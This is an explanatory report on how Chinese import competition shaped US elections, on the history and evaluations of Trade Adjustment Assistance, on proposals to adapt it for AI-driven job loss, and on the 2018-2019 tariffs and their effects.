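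Autor and colleagues found signs of the same pattern. They counted a district as safe if one party won at least 55 percent of the vote there in every election from 2002 to 2010, which made 124 districts safely Republican, 129 safely Democratic and the other 179 competitive. For each point of exposure, Republican gains in competitive districts added 6.1 points to the party's overall share. Republican losses subtracted 6.2 points in safe Republican districts and 1 point in safe Democratic districts.

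None of these three estimates is statistically significant, and the result partly follows from how the districts were classified. A Democratic district that swung to the Republicans in 2010 counts as competitive because it swung, so Republican gains were bound to show up mostly in competitive districts. In another check that avoids this problem, the same researchers found that exposure made Republicans more likely to win by margins of up to 20 points and less likely to win by larger margins.

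Exposure to Chinese imports had no visible effect on which party won House seats until 2010, when most of the import growth was over. The midterm election that year followed a deep recession and brought many supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, into Congress. In about 16 percent of the country, the House seat changed party in 2010, compared with 7 percent in 2008. Local job losses alone can't explain why the effect came so late. They probably made some districts easier to flip, and Republicans flipped them once national politics favored the party.

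The new Republicans were mostly conservatives. Autor and colleagues rated each winner's ideology by who had donated to the campaign, then split each party's members at the 2002 midpoint. By 2016, the more exposed district was 13 points more likely to have a conservative Republican representative and about 11 points less likely to have a moderate Democrat. The likelihood of having a moderate Republican or a liberal Democrat fell only slightly.

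### Majority-white and majority-minority areas

These averages combine different responses in majority-white counties and other counties. The researchers divided counties by whether non-Hispanic whites made up most of the voting-age population in 2000. All the Republican gains in seats came from the majority-white counties, where conservative Republicans replaced moderate Democrats. In the other counties, exposure raised the likelihood that a liberal Democrat would hold the seat by 2016 by 21.5 percentage points, and lowered the likelihood that a moderate Democrat would by 21.1 points.

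Republicans replaced Democrats in majority-white areas, while in majority-minority areas one kind of Democrat replaced another, which left the party balance there unchanged. Majority-white counties contained about 86 percent of congressional districts, so the movement toward both extremes gave Republicans a net gain in seats.

The estimates for liberal and moderate Democrats in majority-minority areas are among the most statistically secure in the study, at 2.7 and 3.3 times their standard errors. However, they rest on the equivalent of only 62 districts, and the researchers warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of a false positive. County results also can't show how people of each race voted. The television data are more informative about race because they record the race of each household's head. From 2004 to 2016, the shift toward Fox News was two to three times larger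 in white households than in other households of the same age group.

Leonardo Baccini and Stephen Weymouth found a similar division when they studied manufacturing layoffs from all causes. In places with many layoffs, white voters were more likely to vote Republican for president and Black voters were more likely to vote Democratic. After NAFTA, too, white opponents of imports moved toward the Republicans much more than nonwhite opponents did. Three studies using different methods thus found that the same economic loss led to different votes depending on race, and this finding is better supported than any single estimate of how much Republicans gained.

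### The early gains for Democrats

The results differ if the comparison starts before 2002. Che, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Did Trade Liberalization with China Influence US Elections?*, compared elections before and after Congress granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000. Until then, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4 percent to 34 percent if Congress had refused to renew China's access to low tariffs. To measure each county's exposure, they calculated this potential increase for each industry and averaged it across the county's jobs. Nearly all the differences between industries came from tariffs set in 1930, so an industry's recent decline could not have caused its exposure.

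During the 1990s, the more exposed counties showed no distinct trend in House elections. Relative to the 1990s, Democrats' share of the House vote from 2002 to 2008 was 2.2 points higher in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Exposure had a smaller effect on Senate elections and none on presidential elections. The Democratic advantage in House elections shrank after 2008 and was gone by 2016.

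The later decline is less well established than the early gain, because when Che and colleagues estimated one effect for 2002 to 2008 and another for 2010 to 2016, the two were not statistically different. The early gain disappears if the analysis leaves out other features of the counties, such as income, education and age. They reply that these features had their own effects on voting after 2000, which could hide the effect of trade. They are probably right to include them, but the result deserves less confidence because it depends on these adjustments. The size of the effect also seems uncertain, since the estimate tripled to 7 points when they converted the county votes into approximate results for congressional districts.

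The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they start at different times. About two-thirds of the steep fall in factory jobs between 2000 and the Great Recession came between the November 2000 and November 2002 elections, so voters had already had time to react by 2002. In a hypothetical exposed county, Democrats might win 50 percent of the vote in the 1990s, 53 percent in 2002 and 50 percent in 2016. A study that starts in 2002 would find a three-point Republican gain, while one that starts in the 1990s would find a Democratic gain that later vanished.

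Che and colleagues checked this explanation by applying both teams' measures of exposure to county votes from 2002 to 2010. Both measures gave an effect close to zero. Autor and colleagues also found this for the House vote over those years.

The presidential results still conflict. Autor and colleagues, who compare only elections with no incumbent running, find that exposed counties had shifted about a point toward the Republicans by 2008. Che and colleagues find no shift using every presidential election from 1992 to 2008. Since voters tend to favor a sitting president, the choice of elections could easily account for a difference of one point.

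Che and colleagues think voters in exposed places supported whichever party was more likely to restrict trade. House Democrats became much more hostile to trade bills than Republicans were after George W. Bush took office, but the difference faded as the Tea Party rose. Similarly, Democrats lost support over NAFTA among people who had counted on them to limit imports. Che and colleagues' analysis also suggests that counties exposed to NAFTA voted less Democratic after 2000 than in the 1990s, though that result is only marginally significant.

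The explanation fits House elections better than presidential ones. If Autor and colleagues are right, exposed counties were moving toward the Republican candidate in 2008, when it was John McCain, who supported free trade. Almost none of the shift they measure came later, when Trump was promising tariffs.

### Why voters moved away from the center

Autor and colleagues discuss several reasons why lost factory jobs might help more extreme politicians. One is that factory closures increase competition for public money, because more residents claim government benefits while local tax revenue falls. White voters may expect conservative Republicans to favor their interests, and Black and Hispanic voters may expect liberal Democrats to favor theirs.

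Import competition may also change how people see themselves. In a model by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini, voters can identify with their economic class, in which case they argue about taxes and redistribution, or with a nation or culture. As globalization accelerates, the cultural division can replace the class division. People who lose from trade then demand more protection but less redistribution, even though redistribution might help them. In a related model by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, foreign competition strengthens people's attachment to a group such as the white working class.

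Politicians may also exploit these divisions. Edward Glaeser and colleagues argue that candidates take extreme positions on divisive issues to bring out their own supporters. This would help explain why exposed districts had larger donations from committed partisans and more narrow Republican victories.

The racial division in the results fits all of these accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the others. Support for tariffs is somewhat more useful. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that House members from exposed districts voted for more protection regardless of party. The identity models predict this, while competition for public money gives no particular reason to expect it. But people who just wanted to keep their jobs would also support tariffs, so this evidence doesn't establish a change of identity.

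A better test would be whether people in exposed places came to want less redistribution, which is the unusual prediction of the Gennaioli and Tabellini model. The researchers' survey data on political beliefs included too few people in each commuting zone for precise estimates. They conclude that they can't separate the explanations, but suspect that economic shocks strengthen group identities, which politicians then exploit. They do rule out a general national shift to the right as the full explanation, because liberal donors and liberal Democrats also gained in exposed places.

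### Economic hardship or status threat

Mutz (2018), in *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*, rejects the idea that people voted for Trump because they had lost jobs or income. She used a survey of the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. She compared each person's answers across the two years, so a lifelong trait such as growing up in a factory town could not distort the results.

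People were no more likely to move toward Trump if their incomes had fallen, if they had begun looking for work, or if they had come to think that trade was hurting their family's finances. Living in an area with high unemployment or many factory jobs made no difference either.

Changes in how people saw the candidates mattered more. In 2012, Americans on average placed Barack Obama, Mitt Romney and themselves near the middle of a seven-point scale on trade. By 2016, public opinion had turned against trade, and people placed Clinton more than twice as far from the average American as they placed Trump. Mutz estimates that the candidates' new positions on trade raised the probability of voting for Trump by almost 5 percentage points, and their positions on China by about half as much. People who had become more supportive of hierarchy between social groups also moved toward him, but this added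 only about one point.

She interprets all of this as status threat, white Americans' fear that their group was losing its dominance at home and their country its dominance abroad. On this view, people oppose trade with China largely because of concern for national standing and hostility to foreigners. The interpretation depends on treating trade as a cultural issue. The candidates' positions on trade had a larger effect in her results than any other issue or attitude, but a worker in Martinsville could oppose trade with China for purely economic reasons.

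In *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote*, Morgan (2018) reanalyzed Mutz's data and made a similar objection. Morgan concluded that Mutz's second supporting survey, which interviewed people only once, could not show the relative importance of economic interests and status threat. A Hoover Institution essay (2024) cites their exchange as an example of how scholars can classify the same variable as either cultural or economic.

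The timing of Mutz's study also limits its use as evidence against the research on Chinese imports. She compared people only with themselves between 2012 and 2016, which left out most of the damage that Chinese imports had done. Someone who lost a furniture job in 2003 and had worked for low pay ever since would show little change in income over those four years. Her estimate for people looking for work is also too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

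Her findings are still good evidence against a popular explanation, that recently laid-off workers punished the party in power. Autor and colleagues' results don't depend on that explanation, because shopkeepers, retirees and parents in a declining town can change their votes without losing a job themselves, and candidates can win their support by talking about trade. The dispute over status threat is about what trade meant to these voters, which neither side can settle with its data.

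### Local conditions and public opinion

Ansolabehere and Aviña (2025), in *People not Places*, found little sign that Chinese competition changed what people in affected places thought, even if it changed how those places voted. They combined national surveys from 2006 to 2023, covering about 642,000 people and 300 questions on trade, immigration, international cooperation and the military, and compared people's answers with what had happened in their county or zip code.

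People in counties with a larger rise in Chinese imports, or more petitions for help from workers displaced by trade, held much the same views as people elsewhere. Ansolabehere and Aviña found that almost all the relationships between trade exposure and people's views were negligible by the standard they had set. The main exception was that residents of counties with many factory jobs in 1990 were less favorable to immigration, which could reflect how rural those counties were. The researchers think the backlash came from growing disagreement between political camps, and that opinion overall shifted little against globalization.

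Unlike a shift-share study, their comparison does not try to separate the effect of imports from the many other differences between places, so it could miss a real effect. Countywide averages could also hide white and nonwhite residents moving in opposite directions, as the election results suggest they did.

More importantly, votes can change while opinions stay the same, as happened after NAFTA. The same could have happened with China if job losses made trade matter more to people who already disliked it. The surveys are therefore evidence against the claim that the China shock made people more hostile to foreigners, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it changed elections.

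### The reliability of shift-share results

The method behind most of these studies also has weaknesses. In *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, an unfinished review that his advisers posted after his death, Park (2025) explains two ways researchers can justify such a study. They can argue that each place's mix of industries is unrelated to other causes of political change. That is hard to believe of Southern textile towns, which were also whiter and more religious than many places. Or they can argue that the industries in which Chinese imports surged were not those whose towns were already changing politically for other reasons.

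The American studies of Chinese imports fit the second argument better. Under that argument, the towns themselves can be unusual, provided that imports grew in many industries and no single industry dominates the results. Autor and colleagues had data on 397 manufacturing industries, which helps. Park complains that political scientists often make neither argument properly. Only about half of the articles published since 2021 cite either justification, and many of those state the assumption without testing it.

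He also describes a problem with margins of error. Two furniture towns in different states may share political shocks unrelated to China, because they have similar industries and residents. Treating them as independent evidence makes the results look more certain than they are. Autor and colleagues allowed for such connections within a commuting zone or congressional district, but not between distant towns with the same industries.

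Many of their main results are close to the threshold for statistical significance. If the true standard errors were 20 percent larger, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error would fall from 2.0 to 1.7 for the effect on the chance of a Republican winning a House seat, and to about 1.6 for the presidential effect. This is only an illustration, because Park did not recalculate the American results. He did, however, redo a study of Western European elections by Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig, which had linked Chinese imports to votes for nationalist parties. After he corrected the method, the results were no longer statistically significant.

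This is a good reason to give more weight to patterns that appear in several kinds of evidence, such as the different responses of white and nonwhite voters, than to any one estimate. The job losses are much better established than their effects on elections.

### France, Germany and Britain

The European evidence is mostly similar to the American evidence. Autor and colleagues cite research showing that far-right parties gained more in French and German regions that competed more with imports from low-wage countries, which for Germany included Eastern Europe as well as China. In Britain, Colantone and Stanig found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in 2016. This finding calls for some caution because the same researchers used a similar approach in the separate study that Park corrected.

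The British case is unusual because the vote itself changed policy. An American who voted for a conservative Republican in 2010 helped fill one of 435 House seats, and American trade policy stayed much the same for years. British voters decided a single question in the referendum, and the government carried out their decision by leaving the European Union in 2020. Leaving put up barriers to trade with Europe, but goods from China could keep arriving much as before. If Chinese competition did help produce the result, the new policy did not restrict the imports that had put people out of work.

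## Trade Adjustment Assistance and the attempt to compensate workers

Politicians knew long before the China shock that freer trade would put some people out of work, and in 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to help them. The program paid for displaced workers to retrain and gave them an income while they trained. Congress let it expire in 2022, but people who expect AI to displace workers often propose a similar program.

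### The bargain of 1962

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that if freer trade makes a country richer, its government can tax the winners, repay the losers in full and still have money left over. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how this idea became law. In 1954 David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed aid for displaced workers to a presidential commission he sat on, which rejected it 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the proposal as a senator, and it helped him win labor's endorsement for president in 1960. As president, he wanted to negotiate large tariff cuts with other countries, and *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) describes Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) as part of the package that secured labor's support.

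The program had a political purpose as well as an economic one. Richardson, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance under the United States Trade Act of 1974*, lists the program's goals as easing the transition, compensating injury and helping to "bleed political pressure for protectionism".

For more than six years after it began, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid nobody. Workers had to show that a trade agreement had increased imports and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss, and officials turned down all 26 petitions they received before November 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974, as part of a deal to give the president new powers to negotiate trade agreements, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration then tightened the test again, and the share of claims approved fell from 81 percent in 1980 to less than 15 percent in 1981 and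 1982.

### How a worker got help

Workers qualified as a group, usually everyone who had lost a job at the same plant. Groups of three or more workers filed 38 percent of petitions, their employers filed 36 percent, and unions and state job centers filed the rest (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*). An investigator at the Labor Department in Washington then decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. The investigator looked for a fall in sales due to imports or a move of production abroad and could subpoena the company's records. From 2002, workers at a supplier or customer of an affected company could also qualify.

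Once the investigator certified a petition, it covered everyone the plant had laid off in the previous year or would lay off in the next two. The state got a list of names from the employer and wrote to the workers. *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012), the official assessment, describes the benefits. The program paid for training that could last more than two years. When unemployment insurance ran out, usually after 26 weeks, the program continued weekly payments at the same rate, but mainly to people in full-time training. It also provided some help with health insurance, job searches and moving costs.

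Retraining makes less sense for someone close to retirement, so in 2002 Congress added wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. If they took a job that paid less than their old one, the program paid up to half the difference for two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A worker who went from $40,000 a year to $32,000 could get $4,000 a year. *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, notes that the early rules required applicants to lack easily transferable skills yet find a new job within 26 weeks.

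### Spending and take-up during the China shock

From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 newly displaced workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. Leibenluft compares these annual figures with a multi-year total, the 2 million jobs that Chinese imports may have destroyed, and concludes that the program missed most of the people it was meant for. But at 130,000 a year, TAA would have covered 910,000 workers over seven years, close to the estimated 982,000 factory jobs lost to China from 2000 to 2007.

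The program also had to cover workers hurt by imports from other countries, so it certainly missed many people. But a large part of the shortfall came after certification. D'Amico and Schochet found that only about half of eligible workers received any significant help, and only about half of those received training. Some of the rest must have found jobs quickly and needed no help, but others ran into delays or a lack of money. Workers often waited months or years between losing a job and getting help, and GAO found that states could not meet the demand for training even after Congress doubled the funds between 2002 and 2003.

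Trade Adjustment Assistance was small compared with the gains from trade. By Hyman's figures, a worker who trained for two years received about $20,000 in tuition and $30,000 in income support. American consumers saved an estimated $411,000 for each factory job lost to China, which suggests that the country could have afforded several times as much aid. Even in fiscal year 2010, when more workers qualified than in any other year after 1980, the government budgeted just under $1 billion for the program.

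### Whether the program helped workers

The official evaluation of TAA was discouraging. It followed people who had lost manufacturing jobs, mostly in 2005 and 2006, and compared those who used TAA with similar people who claimed ordinary unemployment insurance and were not eligible for TAA. In the first two years the TAA group earned much less, as would be expected of people in training. In the fourth year they earned either $3,300 less or about the same, depending on the comparison. The evaluators estimated a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making free-trade policies easier to pass.

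Hyman found a much better result by using differences among the investigators who reviewed petitions. Some approved many more than others, and supervisors assigned cases mainly according to who had time. Similar groups of workers could therefore have different chances of getting help just because their petitions went to different investigators.

Hyman measured each investigator's leniency as the share of their other cases that they approved. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80 percent of petitions and a strict one approves 60 percent of similar petitions. If the workers assigned to the lenient investigator later earn $2,000 more on average, that gain must come from the extra 20 percent who qualified. The effect of qualifying is then $2,000 ÷ 0.20, or $10,000. Because investigators specialized somewhat, he compared cases within the same narrow industry and adjusted for each investigator's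 experience.

The study covered about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia. Workers who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance gave up about $10,000 in income while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than workers who did not qualify. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, those who qualified were also about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone. Few people in the places that lost jobs to Mexico or China made such a move.

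The two studies' results differ partly because of timing. The official evaluators followed people for four years. Those who trained returned to the job market during the worst recession in decades, while many in the comparison group had found jobs before it began. The workers in Hyman's study lost their jobs at various times over two decades, and he could follow them into the later years, when training pays off.

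The choice of comparison group also matters. People who expect to find work soon have little reason to spend two years in training, so those who used TAA probably already had worse prospects. The official results support this. When the evaluators compared trainees only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, the trainees were 11.3 percentage points more likely to have a job at the end of the fourth year. Hyman avoids the problem because workers did not choose their investigator.

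His study is the better evidence on whether qualifying for TAA helped, but it covers borderline cases, in which investigators might disagree, at mostly rural, stand-alone factories. The annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year, and he estimates the program's rate of return at 0 to 9.1 percent, so it may only have broken even.

Wage insurance looks more clearly worthwhile. Leibenluft summarizes a later study in which Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the eligibility age of 50. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years, and the program brought in more revenue than it cost.

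### Whether it softened the politics

The evaluators noted that if TAA made free trade even modestly easier to enact, its benefits would exceed its costs. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit 2011) tested part of this by matching TAA petitions to county-level presidential votes in the United States. Between 2000 and 2004, George W. Bush lost more support over local jobs lost to foreign competition than over jobs lost for other reasons, and offshoring hurt him most. He lost less support where the government had certified more of the affected workers for assistance.

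Margalit's comparison can't show whether help reduced people's anger or rejection increased it. The difference matters when designing a new program, because one that raises hopes and then turns many people away could leave voters angrier than no program at all. Leibenluft also cites Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You, who found that Trump did slightly worse in 2016 in counties where officials had approved more petitions.

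Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, found that over 25 years, counties with a history of successful TAA petitions requested fewer tariffs against unfairly priced or subsidized imports than other counties facing similar competition. Rejected petitions had no such effect. The pattern also held within the steel industry, which often requests tariffs. But these counties might have made fewer requests even if the aid changed nobody's mind. When a company moves its factory to Mexico, its former workers are certified for TAA, and the company has no reason to request a tariff on what it now makes there.

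James Dorn notes in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* that unions kept lobbying for protection throughout the program's first two decades. By the 1970s they were calling the program "burial insurance". The local studies suggest that aid reduced the backlash somewhat in the places that received it, but it reached too few people to change national trade politics.

### Promises that lose their backers

Compensation has a basic weakness as a political bargain because workers give their consent before the tariff cut and receive their money afterward, when the government no longer needs that consent. Suppose a trade deal will cost a worker $100,000 in pay and the government promises to replace all of it. If the worker thinks there is only an even chance of getting the money, the promise is worth $50,000, so it makes sense to oppose the deal and keep the tariff, which doesn't require trusting anyone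 to pay later.

Workers had good reason to doubt TAA. Most of its expansions came when a president needed votes for trade legislation: in 1974, in 1993 for NAFTA, and in 2002, when Democrats demanded more aid in return for renewing the president's negotiating powers. In between, administrations neglected or cut the program. The workers it served could do little about this because they had often lost their union and coworkers along with their jobs. Leibenluft contrasts TAA with social insurance programs, which have lasted better. People will defend a pension for decades because they expect to draw it, but few expect to need TAA until their plant closes.

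The 2009 expansion doesn't fit this account. In that year's stimulus law, Congress opened the program to service workers and increased its benefits, with no trade deal at stake. About 280,000 workers qualified in fiscal year 2010. A deep recession can evidently create support for aid too, but the expanded terms lapsed in early 2011, and Congress restored many of them that autumn.

TAA's poor reputation also did harm. *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, cited the official evaluation as a reason to let the program expire. Kim and Pelc found that where members of Congress criticized TAA, fewer constituents applied for it and more appeared to end up on disability benefits. Low take-up then became further evidence that the program was failing.

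### Expiry in 2022

The 2015 law that last renewed TAA also set an end date for it. The program returned to narrower rules in July 2021 and stopped certifying workers a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022). Congress had usually renewed TAA together with the president's trade negotiating powers, but by 2022 neither party was pushing for a new free trade agreement, so the program's supporters had nothing to offer in exchange. In 2021 the program had certified about 107,000 workers, according to the Alliance for American Manufacturing, at a cost of about $750 million a year.

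Workers who had already qualified could keep their benefits, but United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024) counts only 3,110 people still receiving help in September 2023. In autumn 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor was still refusing new petitions and had shut down the computer system that handled them. LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) lists a House bill to revive the program, which was introduced in March with 29 sponsors, all Democrats, and is still in committee. The Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the program.

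### Proposals to copy it for AI

Proposals to extend TAA to automation predate the current concern about AI. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists mentions a TAA for Automation Act from 2019 and proposes a broader program. Automation Adjustment Assistance, designed by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, has drawn the most attention. The AI company Anthropic included it among nine groups of ideas in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025), while saying that the proposals did not necessarily represent its own positions.

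Mittal and Manning suggest starting the program at about $700 million a year, roughly what TAA cost, and expanding or shrinking it as displacement changes. A tax on the AI revenues of very large companies could pay for an expansion. At TAA's cost of about $25,000 per trainee per year, $700 million would support 28,000 people. By Chakravorti's index, 9.3 million jobs are at risk from AI, more than 300 times that number. Supporting 1 million people would cost $25 billion a year, so the share of displaced workers the program could help would depend mostly on whether its budget grew.

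The 1974 trade law set up a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into effect. An automatic trigger would help prevent broken promises, since supporters would not have to win a new vote in each crisis, but only if Congress committed the money in advance.

In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall doubts that AI companies can settle the matter early. He compares their proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that hasn't begun, because the workers who would have to accept it have not yet lost anything or organized. He expects these workers to demand much more if mass layoffs come, including limits on the use of AI. He thinks companies should instead collect and share data on displacement, and help design aid that starts automatically when the data cross a threshold.

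In June 2026 Anthropic committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's economic effects. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to promise support to people whom AI harms financially. Kennedy made the same kind of promise, and workers would have the same reasons to doubt this one.

Retraining is popular, but in a review that Anthropic published in 2026, Roodman and Massenkoff concluded that existing programs would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale. They combined 56 randomized American studies of job training and found that an offer of training raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Programs that train people for specific employers in growing industries did several times better, but attempts to copy them often failed.

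### Proving that AI caused a layoff

A TAA investigator could look for physical evidence, since imported goods pass through customs and a factory that moves to Mexico leaves an empty building behind. AI leaves much less of this evidence. Suppose an insurance company buys AI software for its claims department, sends some work to India, loses a large client and then lays off 20 of its 100 clerks. Even the managers may not know how many of those jobs the software eliminated. If the client left for a cheaper rival that uses AI, AI would have caused some of the layoffs even if the company had never bought the software.

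Investigators were inconsistent even on the simpler question about trade, and Hyman's method works only because they reached different decisions on similar cases. He also found that petitions filed by employers were approved at a rate 22 percentage points higher than those filed by state job centers, probably because employers had the necessary records or were more willing to share them. An AI program would depend at least as much on employers' cooperation.

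OnLabor, a labor law blog, recommends that states follow New York in requiring companies to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff, and that they enroll eligible workers in aid automatically. But what a company reports would depend on what it stands to gain. It might deny using AI to replace people if it feared bad publicity, or blame AI for every layoff if that entitled its former employees to generous benefits at someone else's expense.

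The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, proposes that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and use it, along with information about the particular layoff, to decide who qualifies. Leibenluft similarly suggests presuming that workers in high-risk occupations are eligible. Lists are faster than investigations, but if AI caused 300 of 1,000 layoffs among programmers, a list that included programmers would cover all 1,000, and it would miss a secretary whose job AI eliminated before secretaries were added. These errors still seem preferable to TAA's, because the program put so much effort into excluding ineligible workers that it failed many eligible ones.

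### Help regardless of the cause

The alternative is to help displaced workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. In 1973, Richard Nixon tried to replace TAA with more generous unemployment benefits for everyone, and Brookings lists stronger unemployment insurance among current proposals for AI. Leibenluft favors a high level of support for all displaced workers, with some extra help for those whose skills have lost their value. He points out that it would be perverse to give a well-paid professional replaced by AI much more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

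Universal help would arrive faster because nobody would have to prove what caused a layoff. It would also be easier to defend in Congress, because every worker could imagine needing it. The main objection is cost. TAA certified 280,000 people in one of its busiest years, while tens of millions of Americans leave or lose a job every year. Most of them would not need long-term support, but even a small share would make the program many times larger than TAA. It is also unclear whether general benefits would reduce a backlash as well as targeted ones. The favorable political results come from TAA, in which the government officially recognized that people had lost their jobs because of trade, and a larger unemployment check might not have the same effect.

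Neither approach would do much for people who never get hired. TAA did not cover the young people who would once have gone to work in the factories, because they had not been laid off. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer graduates, many of those who lose out won't qualify for unemployment insurance either.

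## Tariffs as the political answer to lost jobs

While support for Trade Adjustment Assistance was running out, the United States turned back to protection, raising its average tariff on Chinese goods from 3.1 percent to 21.0 percent between 2018 and 2019. Congress never voted on these tariffs, and they brought no measurable gain in jobs to the old factory towns.

### Protest votes in Congress

Members of Congress responded to the China shock. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, compared House members' votes from 1990 to 2010 with the growth of Chinese competition in their districts. Members from harder-hit districts voted for more protection on trade bills, but their votes on other bills did not change. The effect was strongest among incumbents most at risk of losing their seats.

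Chinese competition did not make those incumbents more likely to lose, to face a primary challenger or to see their district change parties. Feigenbaum and Hall think members kept their seats by moving toward their districts on trade. If so, voters can have considerable influence without voting anyone out. The result fits the later finding that exposure had no visible effect on which party won House seats until 2010, the last year in Feigenbaum and Hall's data.

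*From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, a study of congressional votes on China, also finds that import competition encouraged legislators from hard-hit districts to take positions hostile to China. But these positions rarely became law. Few districts had many workers in the affected industries, so their representatives could not form a majority alone. They could vote against trade bills, but some still passed narrowly. The House approved a free trade agreement with Central America by 217 votes to 215 in 2005 and renewed the president's trade negotiating powers by 218 to 208 in 2015.

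Members of Congress could also vote for bills that never became law. In 2010 the House voted 348 to 79 to let the government penalize China for holding down the value of its currency. The Senate ignored that bill but passed its own version the next year, which the House ignored. Legislators in both chambers could tell their constituents that they had voted to get tough on China, although neither bill changed any tariffs.

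### From the 2016 campaign to the trade war

By 2016 candidates in both parties were campaigning against trade agreements. Trump and Bernie Sanders, the runner-up for the Democratic nomination, demanded more protection for factory workers. Their main target was the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), an agreement between the United States and 11 other countries, not including China. Obama had signed it, but Congress had not approved it. Hillary Clinton had praised the TPP as secretary of state but opposed it as a candidate. Trump withdrew the United States from it in his first week as president, which changed no tariffs because the agreement had never taken effect.

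Presidents could raise tariffs without a vote in Congress because Congress had given them the power decades earlier. Section 232 of the 1962 law that created Trade Adjustment Assistance lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. The 1974 law that made the program easier to use allows tariffs against sudden surges of imports under Section 201 and against unfair foreign practices under Section 301.

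Trump used all three. *Help for the Heartland? (Autor, Beck and colleagues, 2025)* describes how the trade conflict grew. In February 2018 Trump put tariffs on washing machines and solar panels, and in March on steel and aluminum from most countries. China and the European Union retaliated with tariffs on American goods, especially farm products. That summer and fall he put tariffs on a wide range of Chinese goods, and in 2019 he added more goods and raised many of the rates from 10 to 25 percent. China responded each time, raising its average tariff on American goods from 8.0 to 21.8 percent.

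In January 2020 the United States and China agreed on goals for Chinese purchases of American goods but left most of the tariffs in place. Joe Biden criticized the tariffs as a candidate but kept them as president. For five years each country taxed the other's goods at an average rate of about 20 percent.

### Measuring exposure to the tariffs

A tariff on Chinese furniture should help an American furniture factory most if it sells mainly to Americans and competes mainly with Chinese factories. In the June 2026 version of their study, Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) measure the protection that each industry received as

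Protectionᵢ = 100 × hᵢ × Σₖ (mᵢₖ × Δτᵢₖ)

where hᵢ is the share of the American industry's output that it sells at home, mᵢₖ is the share of American spending on such goods that goes to imports from country k, and Δτᵢₖ is the rise in the tariff on those imports. Suppose American furniture makers sell 80 percent of their output at home, a quarter of American spending on furniture goes to Chinese imports, and the tariff rises by 20 percent. The industry's protection is 100 × 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 4. (The researchers measure tariff changes in logarithms, which would make this figure slightly smaller.)

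Retaliation matters most to industries that export. To measure an industry's exposure to retaliation, the researchers multiply the share of its output sold to each foreign country by that country's tariff increase, then add up the results. If soybean farmers sell 30 percent of their crop to China and China raises its tariff by 25 percent, their exposure is 100 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5.

To measure how exposed each place was to the tariffs on its industries, the researchers use the same shift-share method as in their work on imports, this time with 373 industries. American tariffs gave the most protection to manufacturing areas of Ohio, Indiana, Michigan, Tennessee, North Carolina and Alabama. Retaliatory tariffs hit some of the same places, along with cotton and soybean areas such as the Mississippi Delta. China accounted for about 95 percent of the exposure to American tariffs and 83 percent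 of the exposure to retaliation.

### No visible gain in jobs or pay

Autor and colleagues tracked monthly employment through the end of 2023, in case companies needed several years to expand. They compared places in the same part of the country with similar shares of factory and farm jobs, and adjusted for earlier trends and for how badly the pandemic had hit each place.

Places with more protection did not have significantly more job growth, either during the trade war or by 2023. The estimate for 2023 is slightly positive but smaller than its standard error. A calculation from the published figures suggests the average zone could have gained at most about 0.2 percentage points of employment, which would be hard to notice in a town that had lost a tenth of its jobs. The estimates show no gain in manufacturing jobs. For industries such as machinery and vehicles, which bought a lot of newly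 taxed materials, the estimates point toward job losses but are imprecise.

Incomes did not rise much either. In the first two years, tariffs raised annual income by about $157 per person in the average zone, and retaliation lowered it by $99. About two-thirds of each change came from capital income, such as profits and dividends. The effects had faded by 2023.

The tariffs reduced imports but failed to create jobs. American purchases from the targeted countries fell, imports from other countries made up only a small part of the drop, and sales by protected American industries rose. But at least half of the increase in sales came from higher prices rather than higher output. Protected companies also increased their spending on machinery much more than they increased their payrolls.

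Like the estimates of jobs lost to China, these local comparisons can't show the effect on the country as a whole. But the researchers also compared whole industries nationwide, which would have detected protected industries expanding in new places, and again found no job growth. It is therefore unlikely that the local comparisons missed a national gain, though neither comparison rules out a national loss from higher prices.

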